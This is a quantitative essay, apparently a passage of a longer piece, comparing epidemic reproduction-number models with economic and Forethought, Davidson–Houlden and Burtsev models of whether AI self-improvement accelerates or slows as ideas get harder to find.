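Some older models treat ideas as the stock that runs out, like the field of subproblems above. Nowakowska's *Epidemical Spread of Scientific Objects* (1973) proposed that the number of papers on a subject next year depends on how many appeared recently and how far researchers have exhausted the subject. The 2012 review gives a simple version, originally Daley's model for the spread of news, in which next year's papers are proportional to this year's papers multiplied by the number of subproblems still open. Only this year's papers count, so a paper stops leading to new ones after a year, which is the equivalent of recovery in an epidemic. The model can leave some subproblems permanently unsolved only because of this assumption, which is hard to defend for AI because an improvement can help research for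 years.

The result also depends on why people stop. Daley and Kendall (1964), in *Epidemics and Rumours*, warned that rumour models may differ, even qualitatively, from what the analogy with disease suggests. In these models, people stop spreading the news when they meet others who already know it. Suppose, similarly, that each new discovery attracted one researcher and each rediscovery made one give up. The workforce would grow until half the ideas were found and then shrink, leaving about 20% of the ideas unfound (own arithmetic). The final-size relation gives the same share for R0 = 2, but here the share would not depend on how fast researchers worked. The field would also have no threshold for growth, because at the start there would be nothing to rediscover and so nobody would leave.

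## Does "ideas are getting harder to find" lower the reproduction number over time?

The random-search model in the previous section starts with a stock of ideas that researchers gradually use up. Economists usually can't count such a stock, but they can measure how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. In most fields that amount keeps growing, which looks like depletion. But in the equation that growth economists use, the reproduction number for research stays constant instead of falling steadily as Re does in an epidemic.

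### What the economists measured

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The effective number is research spending divided by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which is how many such workers the money could have hired. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially, as many growth models assume.

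Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35% a year known as Moore's law. Research effort on chips grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, according to the paper's 2017 working version, which is also the source of the figures below. Growth did not speed up, so each unit of research effort in 2014 contributed one eighteenth as much to growth as in 1971.

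| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Hardening exponent (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | – |
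| Sales of 469 US firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole US economy | since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |

The last column, explained in the next part, measures how steeply improvements become harder to find. The medical rows have no value there because Bloom and colleagues did not measure medical progress as a growth rate. They counted newly approved drugs and, for cancer and heart disease, estimated the years of life saved per publication or clinical trial.

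"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" finds that research productivity across the whole economy halved about every 13 years. The paper includes the whole economy because research on each product might run into diminishing returns while people keep inventing new kinds of product, as when steam power gave way to electricity and later to semiconductors. If new products made up for the diminishing returns, research productivity would have held up in the aggregate.

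The pattern has exceptions. Research productivity on cotton rose by 1.3% a year if crop protection counts as part of the research. The chip figure also depends on whose spending is counted. The fall was 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide measure and 26-fold on the broadest.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. They count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so a technology that gains the same absolute amount every year shows falling research productivity. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why percentage improvement should be the benchmark. That question is reasonable for living standards, but the benchmark seems right for AI self-improvement, because whether a feedback loop accelerates depends on how long each doubling takes.

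Research productivity can also fall for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research that protects their market position. If so, the table overstates how much harder ideas have become to find, much as a fall in Re overstates depletion when people have also cut their contacts.

### The growth equation

Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, proposed a model in 1995 that can account for both steady growth and falling research productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies it to AI. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the equation is

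$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda}\,A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is software efficiency and L is the amount of research labour at work. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery. The hardening exponent, β, describes how earlier progress affects later progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

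$$\frac{dA/dt}{A} = \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

When β is zero, past progress does not affect the growth rate. When β is positive, the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage improvement as A rises. With λ = 1, research productivity is A to the power −β, so each doubling of A divides it by 2 to the power β.

We can therefore estimate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35% a year, which gives a β of about 0.2. In the US economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while the technology behind economic growth improved by about 1.5% a year, which gives a β above 3.

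Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have the lowest β of all the cases where productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues explain that research effort on chips grew faster than anywhere else, which drove productivity down. The speed of the fall is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a field is getting harder unless we also know how much progress the field made in that time.

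If the research workforce stays the same size, any positive β slows growth. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the last, which is 15% longer for chips and more than ten times as long for the economy (own arithmetic). Steady growth therefore requires a growing workforce, and Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to sustain it.

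### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L in the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda}\,A^{1-\beta} = A^{1+\lambda-\beta} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dA/dt}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

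A higher A now increases the research workforce, which raises the growth rate by the power λ, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by the power β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if β is larger.

The same condition can be written in terms of the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ = 1, each unit of effort E raises A by A to the power 1 − β. Integrating, and ignoring the starting value of A, which soon becomes negligible, gives

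$$\frac{dA}{dE} = A^{1-\beta} \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = (\beta E)^{1/\beta}$$

When λ is one, doubling E multiplies A by 2 to the power 1/β, so r is 1/β. For other values of λ, the corresponding ratio is λ/β, provided research effort grows exponentially. Growth accelerates when this ratio is above one.

We can estimate r without knowing λ, which is useful because, according to Bloom and colleagues, economists have no agreed value for λ. When a technology grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. So r, which is λ/β, equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of effort. For chips this is about 35/6.8, or 5 (own arithmetic).

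Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the second doubling needs. The table extends Forethought's examples to a third doubling where needed and adds the matching values of β and r (own arithmetic, λ = 1).

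| Papers needed for the first three doublings | Months each doubling takes | β | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1.58 | 0.63 | Slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 0.58 | 1.71 | Accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the first row, the number of papers needed triples while the workforce doubles, so each doubling of efficiency takes longer. In the last row, the number of papers needed rises by half while the workforce doubles, and the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to eight months. The equation predicts infinite efficiency after eight months, so it must stop holding before then.

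Progress can be fast even when r is below one. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and software efficiency initially doubles in one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take less than three months (own arithmetic).

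Without intervention, an r of exactly one would be a coincidence. Forethought suggests that people might hold progress near r = 1 by slowing research when it seems too fast and removing the restrictions when it seems too slow. It compares this to COVID-19, when governments imposed lockdowns as cases rose and lifted them as cases fell.

### Constant hardening and depletion

The ratio r = λ/β does not depend on A, so if λ and β are constant, r is the same after the hundredth doubling as after the first. If r starts above one, it stays above one however hard ideas become, and the same holds if it starts below.

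In the accelerating row of the toy model, each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, so the tenth needs about 77 papers, compared with two for the first. Research productivity has fallen 38-fold by then, nearly as much as in the US economy since the 1930s. But the computers now run 512 AI researchers, who write 77 papers in four or five days (own arithmetic). Both changes compound, but the workforce grows faster than research productivity falls.

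A high β therefore resembles a short infectious period in an epidemic. Quick recovery can make R0 too low for an outbreak from the first day, but it doesn't make the reproduction number fall over time. Jones's equation with a constant β has no equivalent of the shrinking susceptible share.

Burtsev's model gives the same result. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so that equal steps represent equal percentage reductions in the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. His "frontier hardness", σ, is the rate at which research productivity falls with each step. In Jones's equation, this rate is β at every point on the scale. The feedback from a larger AI workforce is λ, so R_AI equals λ/β, the same ratio as r (own derivation, assuming that the whole benefit of each improvement reaches the next generation of AI systems). If hardness and feedback are both constant, R_AI is constant too.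 In Burtsev's full model, hardness rises as capability approaches a limit, so the self-amplifying phase can end.

This example compares constant hardening with a field that contains only enough ideas for ten doublings of efficiency. In the second field, the ideas are equally hard to find, each raises efficiency by the same percentage, and AI researchers search for them at random. In both fields, the first doubling takes one AI researcher two months, and each doubling doubles the number of researchers (own arithmetic, 30-day months).

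| Doubling | AI researchers | Researcher-months needed, constant hardening | Days | Researcher-months needed, fixed stock | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 60 | 2 | 60 |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | 45 | 2.2 | 34 |
| 5th | 16 | 10 | 19 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 9th | 256 | 51 | 6 | 13 | 1.5 |
| 10th | 512 | 77 | 4.5 | No finite amount | Never complete |

The field with constant hardening keeps accelerating. The field with a fixed stock accelerates faster at first, then fails to complete its last doubling, because random search never quite finds every idea. If we calculate this second field's hardening exponent from successive doublings, it rises from about 0.16 between the first and second to about 0.77 between the eighth and ninth, and is infinite at the end. A rise like this can take the reproduction number from above one to below one.

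Early measurements would not show that the stock was running out. An economist who studied the first two doublings of the exhaustible field would correctly estimate a β of 0.16 for them, lower than the value for chips, and might conclude that the field had a long way to go.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish caught live in shallow water and are easily fooled, but the remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper, so each catch takes longer.

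Besides the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, he cites drugs and agriculture. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15%.

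Thorstad considers the reply that AI researchers might escape the problem. He accepts that they would cope better than people with the growing amount of knowledge a researcher has to master, which is one cause of falling productivity. But he argues that fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents", so a new kind of researcher cannot remove it. He adds that even a slow decline would compound into a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement.

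Jones's equation supports Thorstad's claim about problems and agents, because β describes the field and stays the same whether people or AI systems do the work. Thorstad's compounding argument is weaker because it tracks research productivity but not the workforce, which also compounds. In the accelerating example, research productivity falls by a third with every doubling. Thorstad is right that this becomes a very large fall, but the workforce doubles each time, which more than makes up for it. He notes himself that diminishing research productivity is a claim about what fixed research inputs achieve, not about how much research AI systems can supply. His argument therefore shows that β is above zero, but a slowdown requires β to be above λ.

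Chips are also an awkward example for him. A β of 0.2 corresponds to an r of 5, far above the threshold. If denser chips had produced more chip designers, as more efficient AI software may produce more AI researchers, the equation would have predicted accelerating progress despite the 18-fold fall in productivity. Forethought reports similar returns for AI chips, with the cost of computing halving about five times for every doubling of cumulative research spending. It warns that this figure may be somewhat too high.

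The other fields in Bloom and colleagues' table fit Thorstad's view better. A β of 3.4 for the whole economy corresponds to an r of about 0.3, and the figures for corn give 0.14 and 0.22 (own arithmetic). A self-improving process with returns like these would slow down from the start. Ideas get harder to find in nearly all the fields the economists studied, yet those fields fall on both sides of the threshold, so we can't infer from this trend which side AI software is on. Forethought roughly estimates an r between 0.5 and 2 for AI software, with computing held fixed.

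### How far the reply goes

Forethought's argument is about diminishing returns in general, but it also works as a reply to Thorstad's compounding argument. Forethought accepts that improvements become harder to find, but argues that what matters is whether they do so faster than the AI workforce grows, and the algebra supports this.

The algebra gives less support to the assumption that r stays constant over many doublings. Among other evidence for this assumption, Forethought notes that the cost of many manufactured goods has fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, and that both AI efficiency and the number of AI researchers have grown roughly exponentially. Forethought describes most of its evidence as speculative or indirect. It also expects r to fall eventually, reaching zero at the physical limit of what a fixed amount of computing can do.

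Thorstad also argues that growth at one point on a curve cannot show that growth will continue. He is replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who defended the singularity hypothesis by pointing to Alan Turing, whose design abilities led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The same criticism applies to any estimate of r from past AI research if we extend it over ten further doublings. The exhaustible field in the table above would pass such a test for most of its history and then fail it.

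The data on other technologies give some reason to doubt that β is constant. Bloom and colleagues calculate one value of β for each field over several decades, so their table would not show a change within that period. But in their medical data, research productivity on cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s. The years of life saved per 100,000 people by each clinical trial then fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that, in some areas at least, ideas may become easier to find before they become harder.

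The low β for chips describes four decades of progress, but Thorstad points out that transistors in the best circuits are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. Many forecasters he cites expect Moore's law to end in the 2020s, and most of the others think it has already ended. We could not have predicted this by extending a constant β of 0.2.

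## With a limit on what can be found, when does self-improvement fall back below one?

With a constant hardening exponent, a self-improvement loop whose reproduction number starts above one stays above one. The two models below limit what researchers can find, and their reproduction number is proportional to the room left for improvement. If it starts at R, it falls to one when AI has used up a share 1 − 1/R of the initial room, which is also the formula for the herd-immunity threshold.

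Burtsev puts the limit into his model of delayed feedback, and Davidson and Houlden put one into Jones's growth equation. Both assume that returns decline in this way rather than deriving it from how researchers find ideas.

### What goes into R_AI

Burtsev's model uses four quantities, with capability, x, on a logarithmic scale:

- Recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research. With a gain of 3, a step of 0.01 up the capability scale raises research productivity by about 3%, if nothing gets in the way.
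- Operational closure, χ (chi), is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next AI system.
- Hardness, σ (sigma), is the rate of hardening from the previous section. With a hardness of 2, the same step of 0.01 lowers productivity by about 2%.
- Delay, τ (tau), is the time before an improvement comes back as more productive research.

Then

$$R_{AI} = \frac{\chi\,a}{\sigma}$$

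With a gain of 3, a closure of 0.8 and a hardness of 2, each step adds 2.4% to research productivity through feedback and takes away 2% through hardening, so R_AI is 1.2.

Closure is different from autonomy. It can be high even when people check every AI contribution, provided they check efficiently. A fully automated laboratory can have low closure if most of its results fail evaluation.

To see what R_AI does, suppose a company gets slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed, and call its lead ξ (xi). If there is no delay, and progress runs at speed v, the lead changes at the rate

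$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = v\,\sigma\,(R_{AI} - 1)\,\xi$$

The SIR equation for infectious people, di/dt = c(R0 s − 1)i, has the same form, with vσ in place of the recovery rate c. The company's lead shrinks because it reached harder problems sooner.

The length of the development cycle limits how fast the lead can grow. In Burtsev's equations, at very high research speeds, the lead grows by a factor of R_AI each development cycle, much as cases in an epidemic grow by a factor of the reproduction number each generation. If R_AI is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can at most double every six months, however many researchers the company has.

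### Adding a limit

Burtsev sets a highest reachable capability, X, and assumes that research productivity, leaving feedback aside, is proportional to

$$\left(1 - \frac{x}{X}\right)^{q} \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \sigma = \frac{q}{X - x}$$

He writes β for the exponent q, but β already stands for the hardening exponent here. X − x is the headroom, the distance left to the limit. With X = 1 and q = 2, hardness is 2 at the start, 4 when half the headroom is gone and 20 when 90% is gone. Putting this into the formula for R_AI gives

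$$R_{AI} = \frac{\chi\,a}{q}\,(X - x)$$

If gain and closure stay constant, R_AI equals its starting value times the share of headroom left, just as Re equals R0 times s.

Headroom is measured on a logarithmic scale, so it differs from the amount of efficiency still to gain. If software could become at most a million times as efficient, a thousandfold improvement uses up half the headroom. If every idea raises efficiency by the same percentage, headroom measures the number of ideas left.

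In that case random search makes productivity proportional to the headroom, so q is 1. Burtsev uses q = 2, which makes productivity fall faster. He calls this a structural assumption and notes that the path without feedback still has an exact solution under it. Doubling q has the same effect on R_AI as halving the gain a.

The previous section's exhaustible field had ideas for ten doublings of efficiency. By the formula, its R_AI starts at about 6.9 and falls to one after 8.6 doublings (own arithmetic, with a gain of one per natural-log unit of efficiency and q = 1). Its ninth doubling was the fastest because R_AI fell to one during it.

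Burtsev also proves more generally that R_AI must fall towards zero if capability approaches a finite limit where hardness grows without bound, and the gain stays finite. The exact formula for hardness affects only how early R_AI drops below one. He adds that a breakthrough could move the limit, so the result applies within one research paradigm.

### Burtsev's four scenarios

The scenarios differ only in the recursive gain. Burtsev sets today's capability at x = 0 and the limit at X = 1, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at x = 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at x = 0.8. Closure starts at one half and rises towards one as AI improves, and the delay is half a year. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to match expert surveys that put it around 2050.

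The times in the table are his. The values of R_AI and the crossing points are own arithmetic from his formulas.

| Scenario | Gain | R_AI at the start | Highest R_AI | x where R_AI returns to one | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | Never above one | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weak supercritical | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
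| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

If closure were complete from the start, R_AI would begin at a/2 and fall to one at x = 1 − 2/a. For gains (a) of 3, 6 and 15, x would be 0.33, 0.67 and 0.87. Incomplete closure makes a visible difference only for the gain of 3.

In the weak supercritical scenario, R_AI is above one only between x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, so the self-amplifying phase ends well before AGI. The phase would be very hard to notice, because a chart of capability would show an almost straight line. Feedback and hardening nearly cancel, so the speed of progress stays at about 93–94% of its starting value throughout the phase (own arithmetic, including the delay). Without feedback, progress would have slowed to 49% of its starting speed by x = 0.30.

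With a gain of 6, self-amplification ends between AGI and ASI, and progress between the two averages about 2.7 times the starting speed. With a gain of 15, the system passes both thresholds while R_AI is still above one. Progress between them then averages about 16 times the starting speed, and the interval shrinks to less than half a year (calculated here from his times).

Burtsev says that his values for the gain, the exponent q and the steepness of the rise in closure are not based on direct empirical estimates, and that he chose them to show different kinds of behaviour. The order of events also depends on where he set the thresholds. If he had set the AGI threshold at x = 0.25, the weak supercritical scenario would have reached it during self-amplification.

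### Returns that fall with every doubling

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts when AI takes over all research at one company, and holds the company's computing power fixed. It counts software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

Davidson and Houlden use the growth equation from the previous section with one change. Research needs computing for experiments as well as thinking, and only the thinking grows as software improves. If α (alpha) is the weight of thinking in research, the growth rate is proportional to A to the power λα − β. They write p for λα, the strength of the feedback, and the returns to research are r = p/β. Each doubling of software then changes the time the next one takes:

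$$T_{n+1} = T_n \times 2^{\,\beta - p} = T_n \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

Here T is the doubling time and n counts the doublings so far. Their middle estimates are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give p = 0.3 and r = 1.2.

A constant r above one would imply infinite efficiency in finite time, so they set a limit N doublings away and subtract the same amount from r after each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit:

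$$r_n = r_0\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right) \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_n = 1 \;\text{ when }\; \frac{n}{N} = 1 - \frac{1}{r_0}$$

With r₀ = 1.2, r falls to one after a sixth of the available doublings, compared with a third for r₀ = 1.5 and half for r₀ = 2. If the limit is 40 doublings away, raising r₀ from 1.2 to 1.5 increases the gain made before r reaches one from about 100-fold to about 10,000-fold (own arithmetic).

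### The middle case, step by step

Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days. Their middle estimate of the distance to the limit is 11 years of progress at recent rates, which is 44 doublings at four a year. The table rounds this to 40 and uses r₀ = 1.2 and p = 0.3 (own arithmetic from their equations, with 30-day months).

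| Doublings so far | r | Software efficiency, compared with the start | Time since automation | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 | 0 | 11 days |
| 7 | 0.99 | 128 | 2.4 months | 10 days |
| 14 | 0.78 | 16,000 | 4.8 months | 12 days |
| 20 | 0.60 | 1 million | 7.6 months | 20 days |
| 25 | 0.45 | 34 million | 1 year | 7 weeks |
| 30 | 0.30 | 1 billion | 2.3 years | 8 months |
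| 35 | 0.15 | 34 billion | 19 years | 22 years |

r drops below one after about seven doublings, when software is roughly 100 times as efficient as at the start. By then the pace has risen by only about 15%. Nearly all of the speed comes from the eightfold jump at automation, and the feedback adds little to it.

The company completes about 25 doublings in the first year, 18 of them after r has dropped below one. If the initial pace had continued, it would have completed 32. It completes between four and five in the second year, close to the pre-automation rate of four a year, and fewer than two in the third.

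The conversion from years to doublings does not fit Davidson and Houlden's forecast. They credit software with half of recent AI progress, so software alone has to double eight times to match one year of overall progress and 80 times to match ten. Their largest estimate of the headroom, 16 years, allows only 64 doublings at four a year, yet they give ten years of progress in one year a probability of 18%. Their simulations probably allow more than four doublings for each year of headroom.

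If 11 years instead means 88 doublings, r falls to one after about 15 doublings, when the pace has risen by a third, and the first year brings about 35 doublings (own arithmetic). The acceleration is larger than in the table but still modest, and r still reaches one when a sixth of the headroom has been used.

### The epidemic curve inside the model

The resemblance to an epidemic goes further than the threshold. In the SIR model, the infectious share i changes with each further infection by

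$$\frac{di}{d(1-s)} = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0\,s}$$

In Davidson and Houlden's model, let h be the share of headroom left, and let w be the number of times the pace of progress has doubled since automation, divided by pN. Treating the doublings as continuous, we get

$$\frac{dw}{d(1-h)} = 1 - \frac{1}{r_0\,h}$$

The epidemic and self-improvement models follow the same equation (own derivation). As headroom is used up, the speed-up, measured in doublings, rises and then falls, just as the number of infectious people does as the total number infected grows. Burtsev's model also leads to this equation if the gain and closure are constant and there is no delay.

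The final size from the second section therefore corresponds to the point where research returns to its starting pace. An epidemic with R0 = 1.2 peaks when 17% of people have been infected and ends when 31% have. Research with r₀ = 1.2 is fastest when 17% of the headroom is gone and returns to its starting pace when 31% is gone. The epidemic ends there because the number of infectious people cannot fall below zero, but research continues at less than its starting pace.

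The table shows this for a limit 40 doublings away and p = 0.3. The calculations are my own. The share in the third column comes from the final-size relation, and stepping one doubling at a time gives slightly higher values.

| r at the start | Headroom used when the pace peaks | Headroom used when the pace is back to its starting level | Highest pace, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 1.15 times |
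| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 1.75 times |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 3.8 times |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 13 times |

In both models, progress towards the limit continues for as long as the research does, but the last stretch can be very slow. In the middle case above, the 40th doubling would take about 70,000 years, and Burtsev's path without feedback would take about 2,400 years to use up 99% of its headroom (own arithmetic).

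### How far away is the limit?

Davidson and Houlden estimate the headroom by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research needs 10²⁸ calculations to train and a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold improvement, or four orders of magnitude. They allow for a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

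Next they ask how much better than human learning a learning process could be, and list possible gains:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than one person can take in | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only studying relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
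| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the top of the range to 10, because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The computing used to train AI, adjusted for better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count this as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

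The weakest entry is probably the one for better learning algorithms. A reader asked why it should be 3 to 30 times and not 3 million. Davidson, replying to comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, agreed this part was "especially ungrounded" and said the true uncertainty about the limit was much wider than the simulations assumed.

Past efficiency gains give some reason to expect a nearer limit. Davidson and Houlden note that the research organisation Epoch AI found a 100-fold gain in the efficiency of training a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, but no examples of much larger gains. Another reader pointed out that this measures the reduction in computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability, while the headroom estimate is about how much ability developers can get from a fixed amount of computing, where there may be more room. Davidson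 accepted that this weakened the argument from past gains.

The limit has little effect on the start of the process but a large effect on the most extreme outcomes. When Davidson raised the top of the range for gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the probability of fitting more than three years of progress into one barely changed. The probability of fitting in more than ten years rose by about ten percentage points, from roughly 15%.

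### The headline probabilities

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times, drawing each input at random from a range. The starting value of r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2 that they had already lowered to allow for easy improvements found before full automation. The initial speed-up was between 2 and 32 times.

| Overall AI progress, in years at recent rates | Probability that it takes a year or less | Probability that it takes four months or less |
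|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to trust the results to at most one significant figure. The simulations hold computing fixed, an assumption they consider conservative. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the model starts further from the limit and with a higher r, and the probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%.

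About 42% of the draws start with r below one (calculated here from the range), and some of those can still produce several years of progress in a single year because of the initial speed-up. In the middle case in the earlier table, about three years of overall progress happen in the first year, mostly while r is below one.

Davidson thinks there is a good chance that r falls below one within ten orders of magnitude of improvement, even if it starts above one. Once it does, he expects progress to slow fairly quickly. The table of doublings supports this for the middle inputs, although the slowdown takes months to become obvious.

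### How much depends on the assumed decline

Nobody has measured how r changes as AI software approaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden write that their assumption of a steady decline "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen much sooner, for example because large improvements need experiments too big for the available computing. Or they might stay near their current level until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

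The first 36 of the 40 doublings would take less than eight months if r stayed at 1.2, but they take about 40 years with the steady decline (own arithmetic).

The assumptions also differ in how much less a fixed amount of research achieves once half the headroom is gone. With random search through a pool of equal ideas, research productivity falls to a half. With Burtsev's q of 2 it falls to a quarter, and in the middle case of Davidson and Houlden's model it falls to about 1/120, equivalent to a q of about 7 (own arithmetic). This last drop is so large mainly because ideas in their model already become harder to find at the start, with a β of 0.25. A pool of 40 doublings searched at random would account for only about 0.04 of that 0.25.

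Suppose we keep their starting values but treat the remaining 0.21 as constant hardening, the kind the growth economists measured, and let only the 0.04 grow as the pool empties. Then r falls to one after about 23 doublings of software efficiency instead of seven, which is a gain of about ten million times instead of 100. Both versions begin with r = 1.2 and have the same limit, so we could not tell them apart by measuring r early on.

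## What changes when the easiest ideas are found first?

The SIR model assumes that everyone is equally easy to infect, and the earlier example of an exhaustible research field assumed that all ideas were equally easy to find. Neither assumption is realistic. Some people catch a disease much more readily than others, because of their biology or because they meet more people, and an epidemic tends to infect them first. The people who remain are harder to infect, so Re falls faster than the susceptible share s.

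Suppose half the people in the town of 10,000 are four times as easy to infect as the other half, and R0 is still 2. Re then falls to one after about 3,850 infections instead of 5,000, and about 2,880 of them are in the more susceptible half (own arithmetic). The remaining 6,150 people are on average 81% as susceptible as the town was at the start.

### The modified threshold

Let k be how easily a person catches the disease, relative to the average. Let x be the infection pressure so far, meaning the number of contacts per person that would infect someone of average susceptibility. (In the previous section, x was capability.) The chance that this person is still uninfected is e^(−kx).

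To get from one person to the whole population, we need to know how k varies. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities. Once we set the average to one, a single number v fixes the curve. It is the squared coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, squared. At v = 0 everybody is alike, and at v = 4 most people have low susceptibility and a few have a very high one. Averaging e^(−kx) over this distribution gives

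$$s = (1 + v\,x)^{-1/v}$$

The people still susceptible also follow a gamma distribution with the same v, but their average susceptibility has dropped from 1 to 1/(1 + vx), which equals s to the power v. Re depends on how many susceptible people remain and on how susceptible they are, so

$$R_e = R_0 \times s \times s^{v} = R_0\,s^{1+v} \qquad\text{and the threshold is}\qquad 1 - \left(\frac{1}{R_0}\right)^{1/(1+v)}$$

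Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2022) prove this result in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*. They also cover the case where people differ in how many others they meet. Sociable people then catch the disease early and pass it on to more people, so the exponent rises to 1 + 2v. I calculated the table's figures using R0 = 3.

| v | Threshold, susceptibility varies | Final size, susceptibility varies | Threshold, number of contacts varies |
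|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 94% | 67% |
| 1 | 42% | 67% | 31% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% | 11% |

At v = 1, the whole epidemic infects only the fraction of people who would need to be immune for a uniform population to reach herd immunity. The lower thresholds apply only when people gain immunity through infection. Random vaccination does not reach the most susceptible people first, so it still has to cover 1 − 1/R0 of the population.

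### The dispute over COVID-19

If v was large, the first wave in 2020 might already have brought some regions close to herd immunity. Gabriela Gomes, a biomathematician at the University of Strathclyde, was the best-known defender of this view. She estimated that Portugal would reach herd immunity that autumn, with 10–20% of people infected, and wrote that if monitoring confirmed this, the pandemic was ending in Europe.

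The estimates came from fitting epidemic models to daily case counts. *Herd immunity thresholds for SARS-CoV-2 estimated from unfolding epidemics*, a preprint by Aguas, Corder, Gomes and colleagues, put the threshold at 10–11% for Belgium and 25–27% for England. When they fitted the same data assuming everybody was alike, the thresholds rose to 73% for Belgium and 63% for England.

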